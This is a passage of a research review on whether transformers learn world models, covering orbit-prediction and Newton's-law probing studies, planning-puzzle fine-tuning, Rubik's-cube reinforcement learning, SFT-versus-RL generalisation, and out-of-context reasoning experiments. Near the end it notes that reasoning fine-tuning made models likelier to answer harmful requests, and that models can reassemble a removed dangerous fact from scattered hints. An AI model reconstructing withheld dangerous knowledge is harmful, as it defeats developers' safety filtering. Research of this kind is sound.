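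For the real test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each. Every label was a weighted sum of the six numbers in the state, with new weights for each dataset. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, sorted pairs of inputs into 20 groups by the oracle's score, and averaged the transformer's score within each group. If the transformer extrapolated as the oracle did, the two scores would match in every group and a graph of one against the other would be a straight diagonal line. (For yes-or-no labels and a finite set of states, the same procedure gives R-IB and D-IB.)

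The scores did not follow the diagonal. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

The model may have done poorly because some of the state is hidden. A light planet's path around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so it is almost impossible to infer that mass from a list of positions. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, in which both bodies visibly move around their common centre. They also made the probe easier by giving the model two labelled points from every test orbit, but the result was still poor.

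### Fine-tuning on forces

Weighted sums of a state are artificial quantities, so the researchers also tested one that physicists use, gravitational force. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies as F = G m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. The force on a planet points towards its star.

The researchers first fine-tuned the transformer on the eight planets of the solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points in each orbit. They scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had magnitude 1, which removed the masses from the problem. The model only had to learn that the force points at the sun and grows as the planet approaches it, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor. The oracle in this test predicted the force at each point accurately by averaging the forces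 at the two labelled points with the most similar states.

A larger test used only the size of the force and covered about 10,000 two-body systems with varied masses. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 9,000 systems plus two labelled points from each of the other 1,000. The masses do not change during an orbit, so those two labels are enough in principle to fix the product m₁m₂, leaving distance as the only other variable. The researchers scored the model on the points whose states were closest to those in the training data.

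To find the rule the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. The search could combine the two masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inversion, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran it on five random samples, which they call galaxies, of 1,000 predictions each.

| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions | Formula fitted to the oracle's predictions |
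|---|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |

Three of the transformer's five formulas do not contain the distance. For the version trained on bodies of comparable mass, the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which omits one of the masses and decreases exponentially with distance instead of as the inverse square.

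All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned transformer, which computes a single function, so Vafa and colleagues go too far in concluding that it extrapolates as if it built a different law for each sample. If no short formula describes that function well, we would expect the search to settle on a different poor fit each time and produce five unrelated formulas. The transformer still clearly failed, since the search recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions at the same points.

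The oracle received the masses and the distance directly, so its success shows only that the labels were sufficient for a learner that already had the state, not that any network could have worked out the state from positions. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbits, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

### A prompted test of general-purpose models

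The orbit transformer's training data included no physics texts. To see how models trained on such texts would perform, Vafa and colleagues ran a small test in 2025 on three leading systems of the time: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models and found the full probe too expensive, so they used in-context learning.

Each prompt described a planet orbiting a sun at the origin and listed 450 positions. Ten of the positions came with the magnitude of the gravitational force, identified only as "outcome", and the model had to predict the outcomes for the rest. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas for these predictions than for the orbit transformer's, though the researchers warn that the smaller number of solar systems may explain the difference.

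The models had surely learned Newton's law. Within one solar system the force is a constant divided by r², and ten labels are more than enough to find the constant, so a model that identified the labels as forces could have calculated the rest. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model applies the law of gravity to unexplained numbers beside an orbit, which makes it a fair test of inductive bias but a poor test of knowledge.

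All three models are now several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The closest work is a later, less formal experiment with a different aim, described in Panchekha's *Can LLMs accelerate science?* Panchekha simulated 30 years of observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet as seen from an Earth-like one. He gave ChatGPT Pro the roughly 15,000 readings, describing them as data from a "nanocircuit" experiment so that it could not simply recall astronomy, and asked for the simple geometrical rule behind them.

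During 67 minutes of work, the model considered a sum of two circular motions, roughly Copernicus's picture of the solar system, but never reached Kepler's ellipses. When Panchekha supplied the answer, the model checked it for another 41 minutes and agreed that the data supported it. This was one run on one dataset, and Panchekha concedes that hiding the spherical nature of the measurements may have made the task too hard.

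### Bins and the map of space

Liu and colleagues presented the first reply at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They accept that the orbit transformer did not learn Newtonian mechanics and ask which features of its training were responsible.

Liu and colleagues first examine how the model represents the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis has its own list of 768 numbers, which starts out random. Bins 3,500 and 3,501 are neighbours in space, but their lists are initially no more alike than those of bins 3,500 and 12, so the model has to learn the order of the bins from the sequences. The released orbit transformer had only partly done so, which explains the R² of 0.86 mentioned earlier for its position codes. When Liu and colleagues used these codes to plot a circular orbit, it appeared as four blurred clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

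A simpler experiment showed how the number of bins matters. They trained small transformers on waves in one dimension and measured how well a linear probe could recover positions from the codes. With V bins and D training tokens, the shortfall followed the rule

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

According to this rule, keeping the map equally good when the number of bins doubles takes about 2.2 times as much data. Lengthening the codes beyond eight numbers hardly helped. In larger runs with 7,000 bins, the gains from more data slowed markedly, while cutting the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map. But coarser bins make predictions less precise.

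Liu and colleagues call a poor spatial map a "deal breaker", because a model that cannot recover distances cannot compute gravity. Their evidence that the orbit transformer has a poor map is incomplete, since they probed only its input embeddings, and later layers may hold a better map. The model's forecasts suggest that they do, since it could hardly have predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999 without representing those positions accurately somewhere.

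### Noisy contexts and short memories

Continuous coordinates remove the need to learn a map, but they let small errors grow when a model forecasts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Bins limit this growth by rounding every prediction to a permitted position. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on continuous coordinates, showed them 50 points of an orbit and had them generate the next 50. In the forecasts, the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity.

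To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, continuous coordinates could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had preferred bins.

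Even then, the model did not represent forces precisely. That required a third change, to the number of past positions the model could use. Newton's mechanics needs only two. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × a(t), where a(t) = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term bends the path towards the star, whose mass is M, and the acceleration a(t) is the force per unit of the planet's mass. A model that receives only the last two positions has to compute this bend, but one that receives a hundred positions can instead fit an ellipse through all of them and follow the curve.

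Liu and colleagues trained models of both kinds and used linear probes to look for the two sets of quantities. The Newtonian set was the force and its components. The Keplerian set was the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that gives its direction and elongation.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

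The change between these extremes was gradual. The model with the longer context also made better forecasts, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. But its representation of force was weaker, so predictive accuracy was a poor basis for choosing the model that represented force better.

It is therefore unclear whether the long-context model has failed at anything. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that a world model need not contain Newtonian physics. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving equations of motion, and extending a familiar curve may be just as accurate and require much less computation. Liu and colleagues nevertheless speculate that a model needs the underlying mechanism to handle situations far outside its training data. They did not test this or fine-tune either model on a new task. Their orbits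 were also simpler than those in the original experiment. The time step and star mass never varied, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

### Probing the frozen model

The second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), disputes the test rather than the training, arguing that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. Internò and colleagues trained a transformer as Vafa and colleagues had done, froze its weights, and fitted a linear probe to predict the force from the activations of the tenth of its twelve blocks of layers. They then tested the probe on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the pre-training range, such as unfamiliar star masses.

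| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout of the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small neural network on the frozen model | 0.88 | 23% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.05 | 82% |

The force was much easier to read from the frozen model than from the raw coordinates, even though the model used bins. This counts against the claim by Liu and colleagues that the poor map was a deal breaker. The fully fine-tuned model sometimes did very badly on the planets of our own solar system. Its predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, in effect turning attraction into repulsion. The frozen probe also did poorly on some planets, with a correlation of only about 0.4 for Venus and errors of about 70 per cent in the size of the force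 for Uranus.

Internò and colleagues then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had changed the weights of the first five blocks by less than 2 per cent and those of the deeper blocks by about 10 per cent. Activations in the deeper blocks no longer resembled the originals. Among the units that had changed most, the highest correlations with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star each fell by about 0.15, but the highest correlation with mass stayed the same.

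One proposed explanation for the model's failure to learn a general law is that the fine-tuning data was too narrow. The data came from our solar system, where every planet orbits the same sun, so the star's mass never varied and the forces covered a small range. On this account, fine-tuning taught the model a shortcut that worked for those few orbits and overwrote the features it would need to represent a general law.

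Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in pre-training than it did. Internò and colleagues applied the same methods to networks that predict the flow of gas in simulated stars, using the gas's total internal energy as the target. In a simulated supernova, all the networks predicted the flow badly. The linear probe predicted the energy poorly, with a correlation of about 0.2 and an average error of 140 per cent. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error to 18 per cent. The pre-trained network had learned little about the explosion, so this improvement must have come mostly from the fine-tuning.

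### How far the erasure claim holds

The supernova result is a good reason not to treat success after fine-tuning as evidence of what a model knew beforehand. The evidence that fine-tuning erases physics is weaker. A fall of 0.15 in a correlation means that a feature has weakened but is still present. In one of the gas simulations, a turbulent layer, full fine-tuning did almost as well as the frozen probe (0.81 against 0.83), so changing every weight does not always cause the damage.

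Narrow data cannot explain all of the original failure either. It could explain the result on our solar system, where the star's mass was constant, but the five strange formulas came from the larger test, which used 9,000 systems with varied stars. Internò and colleagues present the first of these formulas as an example of what narrow fine-tuning produces, although it came from the varied data.

The comparison between 0.91 and 0.05 also seems to change both the method and the training data. The frozen probe learned from 10,000 examples drawn from the broad range of the pre-training data, while the fully fine-tuned model learned from the narrow set. The table also includes a model with only its last layer fine-tuned, which scored well below the linear probe even though this method leaves the deeper blocks intact and so cannot erase anything there. Part of the gap must therefore have a cause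 other than erasure, perhaps the training examples or the layer from which the method reads. A fair comparison would train both methods on the same labeled examples.

The formula Internò and colleagues recovered from their probe is only approximately Newtonian. The best candidate was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term made of sines, and the inverse-square part leaves out both masses. The two other candidates they list are a set of nested sines and F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), in which the force grows with distance.

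A deeper problem affects the probes in both replies. The equation for the next position can be rearranged to give

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt².

The acceleration is thus roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a linear probe can read the last two positions and the model's forecast of the next one from its activations, it can also recover the acceleration, however the model arrived at its forecast, even if it did so by tracing an ellipse. Internò and colleagues make a related argument in favour of their method. They prove that, for a model that forecasts by adding a change to the current state, the error of the best linear readout is limited by the model's forecasting error and by how sharply the physical quantity curves. If accurate forecasts make a quantity readable, finding that a probe can read it adds little evidence beyond the accuracy of the forecasts.

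Their control, the linear readout of raw coordinates, is inconclusive because those coordinates do not include the model's forecast. A causal intervention would be more informative. Researchers could alter the force represented in the activations and see whether the predicted path bends accordingly, as the Othello experimenters did with the colour of a disc. Neither reply includes such an experiment.

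The three studies conflict less than they appear to, because each answers a different question. Vafa and colleagues measured how a pre-trained model generalises when it learns a new quantity from a few labels and all its weights can change. Liu and colleagues looked for the training choices that make either force or the shape of an ellipse easy to read from a model. Internò and colleagues asked whether the force could be read from the model before fine-tuning and what happened to it afterwards. Someone who wants to extract physics from a trained network has good reason not to change its weights. But even if Internò and colleagues are right that the model held the right information and lost it during fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model still gives wrong forces, which matters to anyone who plans to use it.

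### Equal fine-tuning after different pre-training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, provide some evidence on whether fine-tuning simply overwrites what a model has learned, in which case how it was pre-trained would make little difference to the result. They pre-trained several transformers of about the same size as the original on 100,000 orbits, keeping the 7,000 bins. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on 25 force labels per orbit and tested it on 424 other points. The tests covered the eight planets of our solar system at two time intervals.

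They scored the direction of the force by its cosine, which is 1 when the predicted direction is exactly right and 0 when it is at right angles to the true one. A model with ordinary pre-training averaged 0.337. Another model, which averaged 0.544, differed in two ways. It predicted each planet's movement relative to its star instead of its absolute position, and during pre-training a small additional network was trained to predict how the model's internal representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next. The second change resembles the next-state training that improved the Manhattan models.

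The advantage persisted when Christou and colleagues changed the orbits without further fine-tuning. On more elongated orbits, the cosine rose from 0.308 to 0.508, and with a star of twice the mass it rose from 0.271 to 0.413. All the models received the same labels and the same amount of fine-tuning, so the difference must come from how they differed before fine-tuning. However, each model was pre-trained only once, and the better score is still low. A cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an arrow about 57 degrees off target, even though the correct arrow always points at the star and the input includes the positions of both bodies.

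A third model predicted future positions more accurately than any other in the study. It has a component that calculates each body's next movement from its distance and motion relative to the others. Its mean squared error was 0.063 square astronomical units, less than half the 0.140 of the model that predicted forces best, but it was less accurate than that model at predicting the direction of the force.

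## Language models fine-tuned to solve planning puzzles

The transformers in the street, board-game and orbit experiments learned from scratch on a single kind of data. In practice, people usually fine-tune a general language model on worked examples of their task. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion weights, on solutions to planning puzzles. They examined whether it had also learned the rules of the puzzles.

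### States and valid actions in Blocksworld

One of the puzzles, Blocksworld, has a table, a few blocks and an arm that can hold one block at a time. A predicate is a template for a statement about the puzzle, such as "x is on y". Filling in particular blocks makes the statement true or false, and the state consists of the truth values of all these statements. Five blocks need 36 statements: 20 about which block is on which other, 15 about whether each block is on the table, is in the arm or has nothing on top of it, and one about whether the arm is empty.

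Suppose that block A is on block B, that B and C are on the table, and that the goal is to have B on C. A plan needs four actions: unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B, and stack B on C. An action is valid only if certain statements, its preconditions, are true in the current state. At the start, unstacking A and picking up C are the only valid actions of the 18 conceivable with three blocks. The robot arm cannot pick up B because A is on top of it. Unstacking A makes "A is on B" and "the arm is empty" false, which changes the set of valid actions.

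The second puzzle, Logistics, involves flying packages between cities. In both, the model received the start state and the goal as text and wrote the whole plan in one go. The training plans listed only actions, so the model had to keep track of the states in between by itself. (The researchers also trained versions that write out the full state after each action.)

### Optimal plans and random walks

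Emami and colleagues compared three training sets. The first contained plans, which they call optimal, from a standard planning program. For the second, they started from a random state, took two to five valid actions at random, and made the resulting state the goal. Such random walks often undo their own steps, for example by picking up a block and putting it straight back down, so the third set contained only random walks that never revisited a state. All three sets had the same number of plans, about 22,000 for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics.

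The models that wrote only actions reached the goal on average in 99.2 per cent of new puzzles of familiar size, which had three to five blocks or three or four packages. This score was almost the same for every training set.

The researchers stopped each plan at a random step and added every possible next action in turn, valid or not. They then trained linear probes on the activations to predict whether the added action was valid and which statements about the state were true. From the middle layers onwards, the probes for validity were almost perfect for every training set. The probes for individual predicates varied in accuracy. They were perfect on "the arm is empty" but poor on "x is on y", and in Logistics they did worst on the location of packages.

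These two results seem to conflict, because unstacking x from y is valid only if x is on y. But a transformer can look back at the start state and all earlier actions, so it may work out where a block is only when an action mentions that block. It would then judge actions correctly without tracking the whole arrangement at every step. Gemma was not probed before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the information fine-tuning added.

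Under the other measure, a model passed a puzzle if it assigned every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one.

| Training set | Blocksworld | Logistics | Average, including versions that write out states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Random walks without repeated states | 36% | 33% | 29% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% | 9% |

The order matches the results for taxi routes and Othello, where random data also produced the best scores. However, a model that had learned the rules perfectly and always took the best next step could fail this test. All the models gave their most likely action a probability close to 1. After training on optimal plans, they gave almost no probability to any other action, so the ranking of the remaining actions had little to do with the rules. Excluding repeated states probably has a similar but weaker effect, since the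 model never trains on a valid action that leads back to an earlier state. The near-perfect validity probes support this explanation, because they show that the models trained on optimal plans separated valid actions from invalid ones internally.

### Puzzles with more blocks

The rules of Blocksworld do not depend on the number of blocks. Emami and colleagues therefore tested the models on 261 puzzles with six to ten blocks, after training them on puzzles with at most five.

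| | 6 blocks | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks: goal reached | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks: plan valid | 72% | 60% | 55% | 51% | 58% |
| No repeated states: goal reached | 53% | 28% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| No repeated states: plan valid | 53% | 30% | 14% | 16% | 4% |
| Optimal plans: goal reached | 59% | 31% | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Optimal plans: plan valid | 64% | 40% | 23% | 16% | 10% |

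The models that had been best at ranking actions did not reach a single goal, even though more than half of their plans broke no rules. This is most likely because their training plans all ended close to where they started. Moving one block takes two actions, so a walk of five actions can move at most two blocks, and fewer if it undoes a step. A model can fit such plans without learning how to work towards a distant goal. The experiment tests a model's knowledge of what each action does, which is its world model, together with its ability to choose among valid actions, which planning also requires.

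Emami and colleagues conclude that training on random walks without repeated states makes models more robust. These models did better than models trained on ordinary random walks, but models trained on optimal plans did slightly better than both. The results for optimal plans varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points on six-block puzzles across three training runs, so optimal plans and walks without repeated states cannot be ranked with confidence.

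On the larger puzzles, the random-walk models' probabilities no longer separated valid actions from invalid ones, but linear probes still did, a mismatch like the one in the chess models. Emami and colleagues did not intervene on the activations to test whether the models used the information the probes detected.

### State prediction before reinforcement learning

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a better representation of the state leads to better solutions. They trained small transformers from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's Cubes. Each training sequence listed the colours of a scrambled cube, followed by the shortest series of moves that solves it.

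The researchers compared three ways of training. One group of models learned only to predict the next move. A second group first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, and then learned to solve cubes. A third learned both tasks together. Linear probes read the cube's state more accurately from the two groups trained to predict states. The researchers also edited the models' activations to represent a different cube state, as in the Othello experiments. Models trained to predict states switched more often to a move that suited the new state, so they relied more on their internal representation of the cube.

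All the models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model made eight attempts at each cube, earning a reward of 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. The method subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that cube.

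| Training (3×3×3 cube) | Half the data | All the data | Half the data, then reinforcement learning on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 14.7% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| States first, then moves | 23.5% | 24.2% | 27.9% |
| States and moves together | 25.7% | 26.8% | 29.6% |

Reinforcement learning added 2.2 percentage points to the scores of models trained only on moves and 4.4 to those of models trained on states first. Relative to their starting scores, the gains were similar, at 15 and 19 per cent. Most of the benefit of state prediction had appeared before reinforcement learning began.

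In a second experiment, the researchers trained 41 models for each cube, varying only the amount of state prediction and keeping the later stages short. On the small cube, state prediction made reinforcement learning possible. Without it, the model solved about 0.01 per cent of cubes both before and after reinforcement learning, because it had almost no successes to learn from. With the most state prediction, reinforcement learning raised the share of cubes solved from 12.9 to 37.7 per cent. On the larger cube (using scrambles at most 11 moves from solved), reinforcement learning added 6.4 percentage points without state prediction and 6.1 with the most.

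Gupta and colleagues' evidence that state prediction produces a better solver is much stronger than their evidence that better world models produce larger gains from reinforcement learning. Solving accuracy rose with state prediction on both cubes, but the correlation between probe accuracy and the gain from reinforcement learning was 0.80 on the small cube and only 0.35 on the larger one. The correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.84 when the researchers leave out the seven models with the worst probe scores. They argue that such models either never succeed or solve only easy cubes, but excluding them removes the cases that fit the claimed relationship least well.

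When data are limited, too much training on state prediction also hurts performance. When the researchers divided a fixed dataset between the two tasks, the best results after long training came from using about an eighth of it for state prediction. With a larger share, the models had too few examples of solutions.

### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Gemma learned its puzzles by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Many researchers have suspected that SFT teaches surface patterns and that reinforcement learning (RL) teaches rules. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) gave this idea its slogan with the title of their paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained a Llama model with 11 billion weights on two tasks and then changed one rule in each.

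In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate in the test from 11.5 to 15.0 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 3.4 per cent. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. On the text version of this task, reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step under the new rule from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 1.3 per cent.

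Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found the cause of such collapses using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on answers alone, the model Qwen2.5-7B solved 98 per cent of familiar Sokoban puzzles. When the prompt renamed the moves from "up", "down", "left" and "right" to the numbers 1 to 4, it solved none. The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones, and the success rate rose to 93 per cent. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

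Lin and colleagues tried two remedies. They replaced the names of the moves with random words in each training example and added worked reasoning to the answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed as numbers | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| Answers, varied names | 91% | 89% | 33% | 9% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 80% | 57% | 28% |
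| Worked reasoning, varied names | 100% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

Varying the names removed the shortcut but did not help with harder puzzles, whereas worked reasoning did. A model can therefore learn to follow one stated rule without learning a method that works on larger versions of the task.

The amount of training also affects the comparison. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on 20,480 worked solutions in mathematics. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, but its other abilities had improved little or declined. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44 to 63 per cent on graduate-level science questions and from 38 to 55 per cent on programming, although both scores had dipped early in training. Weaker models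 mostly learned to write longer answers. The training also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that earlier comparisons were uneven because reinforcement learning typically uses several attempts at every problem, while supervised fine-tuning receives one correct solution. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning did worse than reinforcement learning when it used one solution per problem. It caught up when it was trained on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used (about 138,000, including wrong ones), and it did better than reinforcement learning with the best mixture of sources.

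However, 90 per cent of that mixture came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The worked reasoning in the Sokoban study also came from such a model, and the reinforcement learning results used for comparison there were sometimes weak. The Llama version solved only 43 per cent of familiar puzzles. The replies show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on a general method when the examples contain one, but not that it could replace the reinforcement learning that helped produce those examples.

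Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can also be combined. Chu and colleagues needed to do some supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model's answers were too irregular for reinforcement learning to work. Studies collected in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that this first stage helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can harm a strong one.

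### How widely the training examples range

Coverage, the range of situations and solutions in the training data, helps explain several of these results. Hou and colleagues had another model label the methods in their mathematics solutions and found 138, most of them rare. Models trained on larger datasets, which contained more of the rare methods, used those methods more often and more successfully on problems outside mathematics.

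More coverage is not always better, as with the random-walk planners. In *How to Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off in language models that they fine-tuned to predict the result of an action in a text game, an online shop or a conversation. An agent collected the training data while trying to complete tasks, and the researchers set how often it explored instead. An agent then used each model's predictions to plan. In all four environments they compared, the fine-tuned models worked best when 75 per cent of the actions were exploratory, and worst when none or all of them were. An agent rarely encounters the results of a mistake if it only pursues its goal, and may seldom reach the states that matter for success if it only explores.

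Fine-tuning was almost useless with a few dozen examples, began to work at around 80, and was still improving at 2,560. Putting similar past examples in the prompt, a form of in-context learning, came close to its best performance with only 40.

Repeating training examples can matter as much as having a broad range of them. Ren and colleagues compared eight passes through 2,500 solutions with one pass through 20,000, using the same number of training steps. The model trained with repetition scored 60 per cent on science questions, and the other scored 47 per cent. A model may need to train on a long worked solution several times before it learns the method, so a broad dataset can look ineffective only because training stopped early.

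### A theory of how pre-training shapes fine-tuning

*A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) derives the effects of training mathematically, rather than observing them as the experiments above do, for a network simple enough to analyse. The network's output is a weighted sum of input features, β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and each weight β comes from multiplying numbers in two layers. Fine-tuning keeps the pre-trained first layer and resets the second.

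When several sets of weights fit the fine-tuning data, training finds the one with the smallest total penalty. Each feature's penalty depends on a quantity k, which can grow with the feature's weight after pre-training. If the new weight β is small compared with √k, the penalty is roughly β²/(2√k), so reusing a feature that was important in pre-training adds little to the total penalty. If β is large compared with √k, the penalty grows only slightly faster than β, which favours solutions with a few large weights.

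In an invented example, pre-training used feature 1 but not feature 2, and fine-tuning provides one data point, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the correct answer 2. Any weights with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 fit it. The theory has three extreme cases, which produce different weights and therefore different predictions for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

| Extreme case | What training minimises | β₁ and β₂ | Answer for the new input |
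|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse old features | Squared weights, each divided by the size of its pre-trained weight | 2 and 0 | 2 |
| Learn a few features afresh | Sum of the weights' sizes | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Spread across all features | Sum of squared weights | 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.4 |

Only the first case depends on pre-training. A fourth regime lies between the extremes, where the network is biased toward old features but can also narrow them down to the few it needs. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot have the strongest bias toward old features and the strongest bias toward few features at once.

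Reusing pre-trained features works best when the new task needs exactly those features, and learning new features works best when it needs entirely different ones. The fourth regime works best when the new task needs only some of the old features, as when someone fine-tunes a general model for a narrow purpose.

The size of the weights before pre-training determines the fine-tuning regime. With very large starting weights, fine-tuning does not use what the network learned earlier. Making the first layer small relative to the second shifts the network from only reusing old features towards learning new ones. In this simple network, the balance between the layers affects how the network stores the function it learns in pre-training, but not the function itself. Two networks can therefore give identical answers after pre-training but generalise differently after the same fine-tuning, so testing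 their predictions before fine-tuning could not reveal the difference.

To test whether the theory extends to transformers, the researchers used modular arithmetic, in which the answer is the remainder after division by a fixed number, the modulus. They pre-trained a small transformer on addition and multiplication with the moduli 33, 145 and 194. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli: the original three, three new ones built from the same prime factors (55, 87 and 97), and three that share no factors with the originals (49, 127 and 169). Shared factors can help because the remainder after division by 55, for example, follows from the remainders after division by 5 and 11. Since 5 is a factor of 145 and 11 is a factor of 33, a network that had learned to track those two remainders in pre-training could combine them to work with 55.

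The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. Reducing the starting weights of the transformer's first layer generally lowered its error after fine-tuning, as the theory suggests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuning task was addition or multiplication, and the experiment measured only errors, so it is unknown whether the transformer reused remainders it had learned to track in pre-training.

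## What language models infer from narrow or scattered fine-tuning data

The planning models were trained on complete solutions, so every example showed how the puzzle's rules apply. Fine-tuning data are often less informative, because each example may contain only a fragment of a fact, or all the examples may come from one narrow subject. Models trained on such data have sometimes worked out an answer that no single example contained, and at other times have failed to infer "B is A" from "A is B". Researchers call it out-of-context reasoning when a model answers a question using information that was in its training data but is not in the prompt.

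### Naming a city from its distances

A developer might remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data but leave hints to it scattered across other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model could piece such hints together, running five experiments with harmless facts on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

In one experiment, researchers gave five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) code names such as "City 50337". Each training example stated the distance or compass direction between a coded city and a known one, for instance that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance only places the coded city on a circle around the known one. Three exact distances would generally fix its position, but the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km and rounded the results, so a model had to combine many examples. They also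 used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby city could reveal the answer.

Ten copies of GPT-3.5 were each fine-tuned on about 25,000 examples. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56 per cent of the time on average, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. They could also answer questions that needed a further step. When offered five dishes, four of them from neighbouring countries, they gave the local one a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

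Paris is a likely answer to almost any question about an unnamed city, so the researchers used baselines to rule out lucky guesses. For open questions, the baseline was how often the models gave the same name when asked about a randomly chosen code. For multiple-choice questions, it was the original model's score. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines. The researchers also put up to 200 training examples in the original GPT-3.5's prompt, without letting it reason in writing, and it failed to identify the cities. The fine-tuned models therefore probably worked out the cities during training rather than by recalling a few examples when asked.

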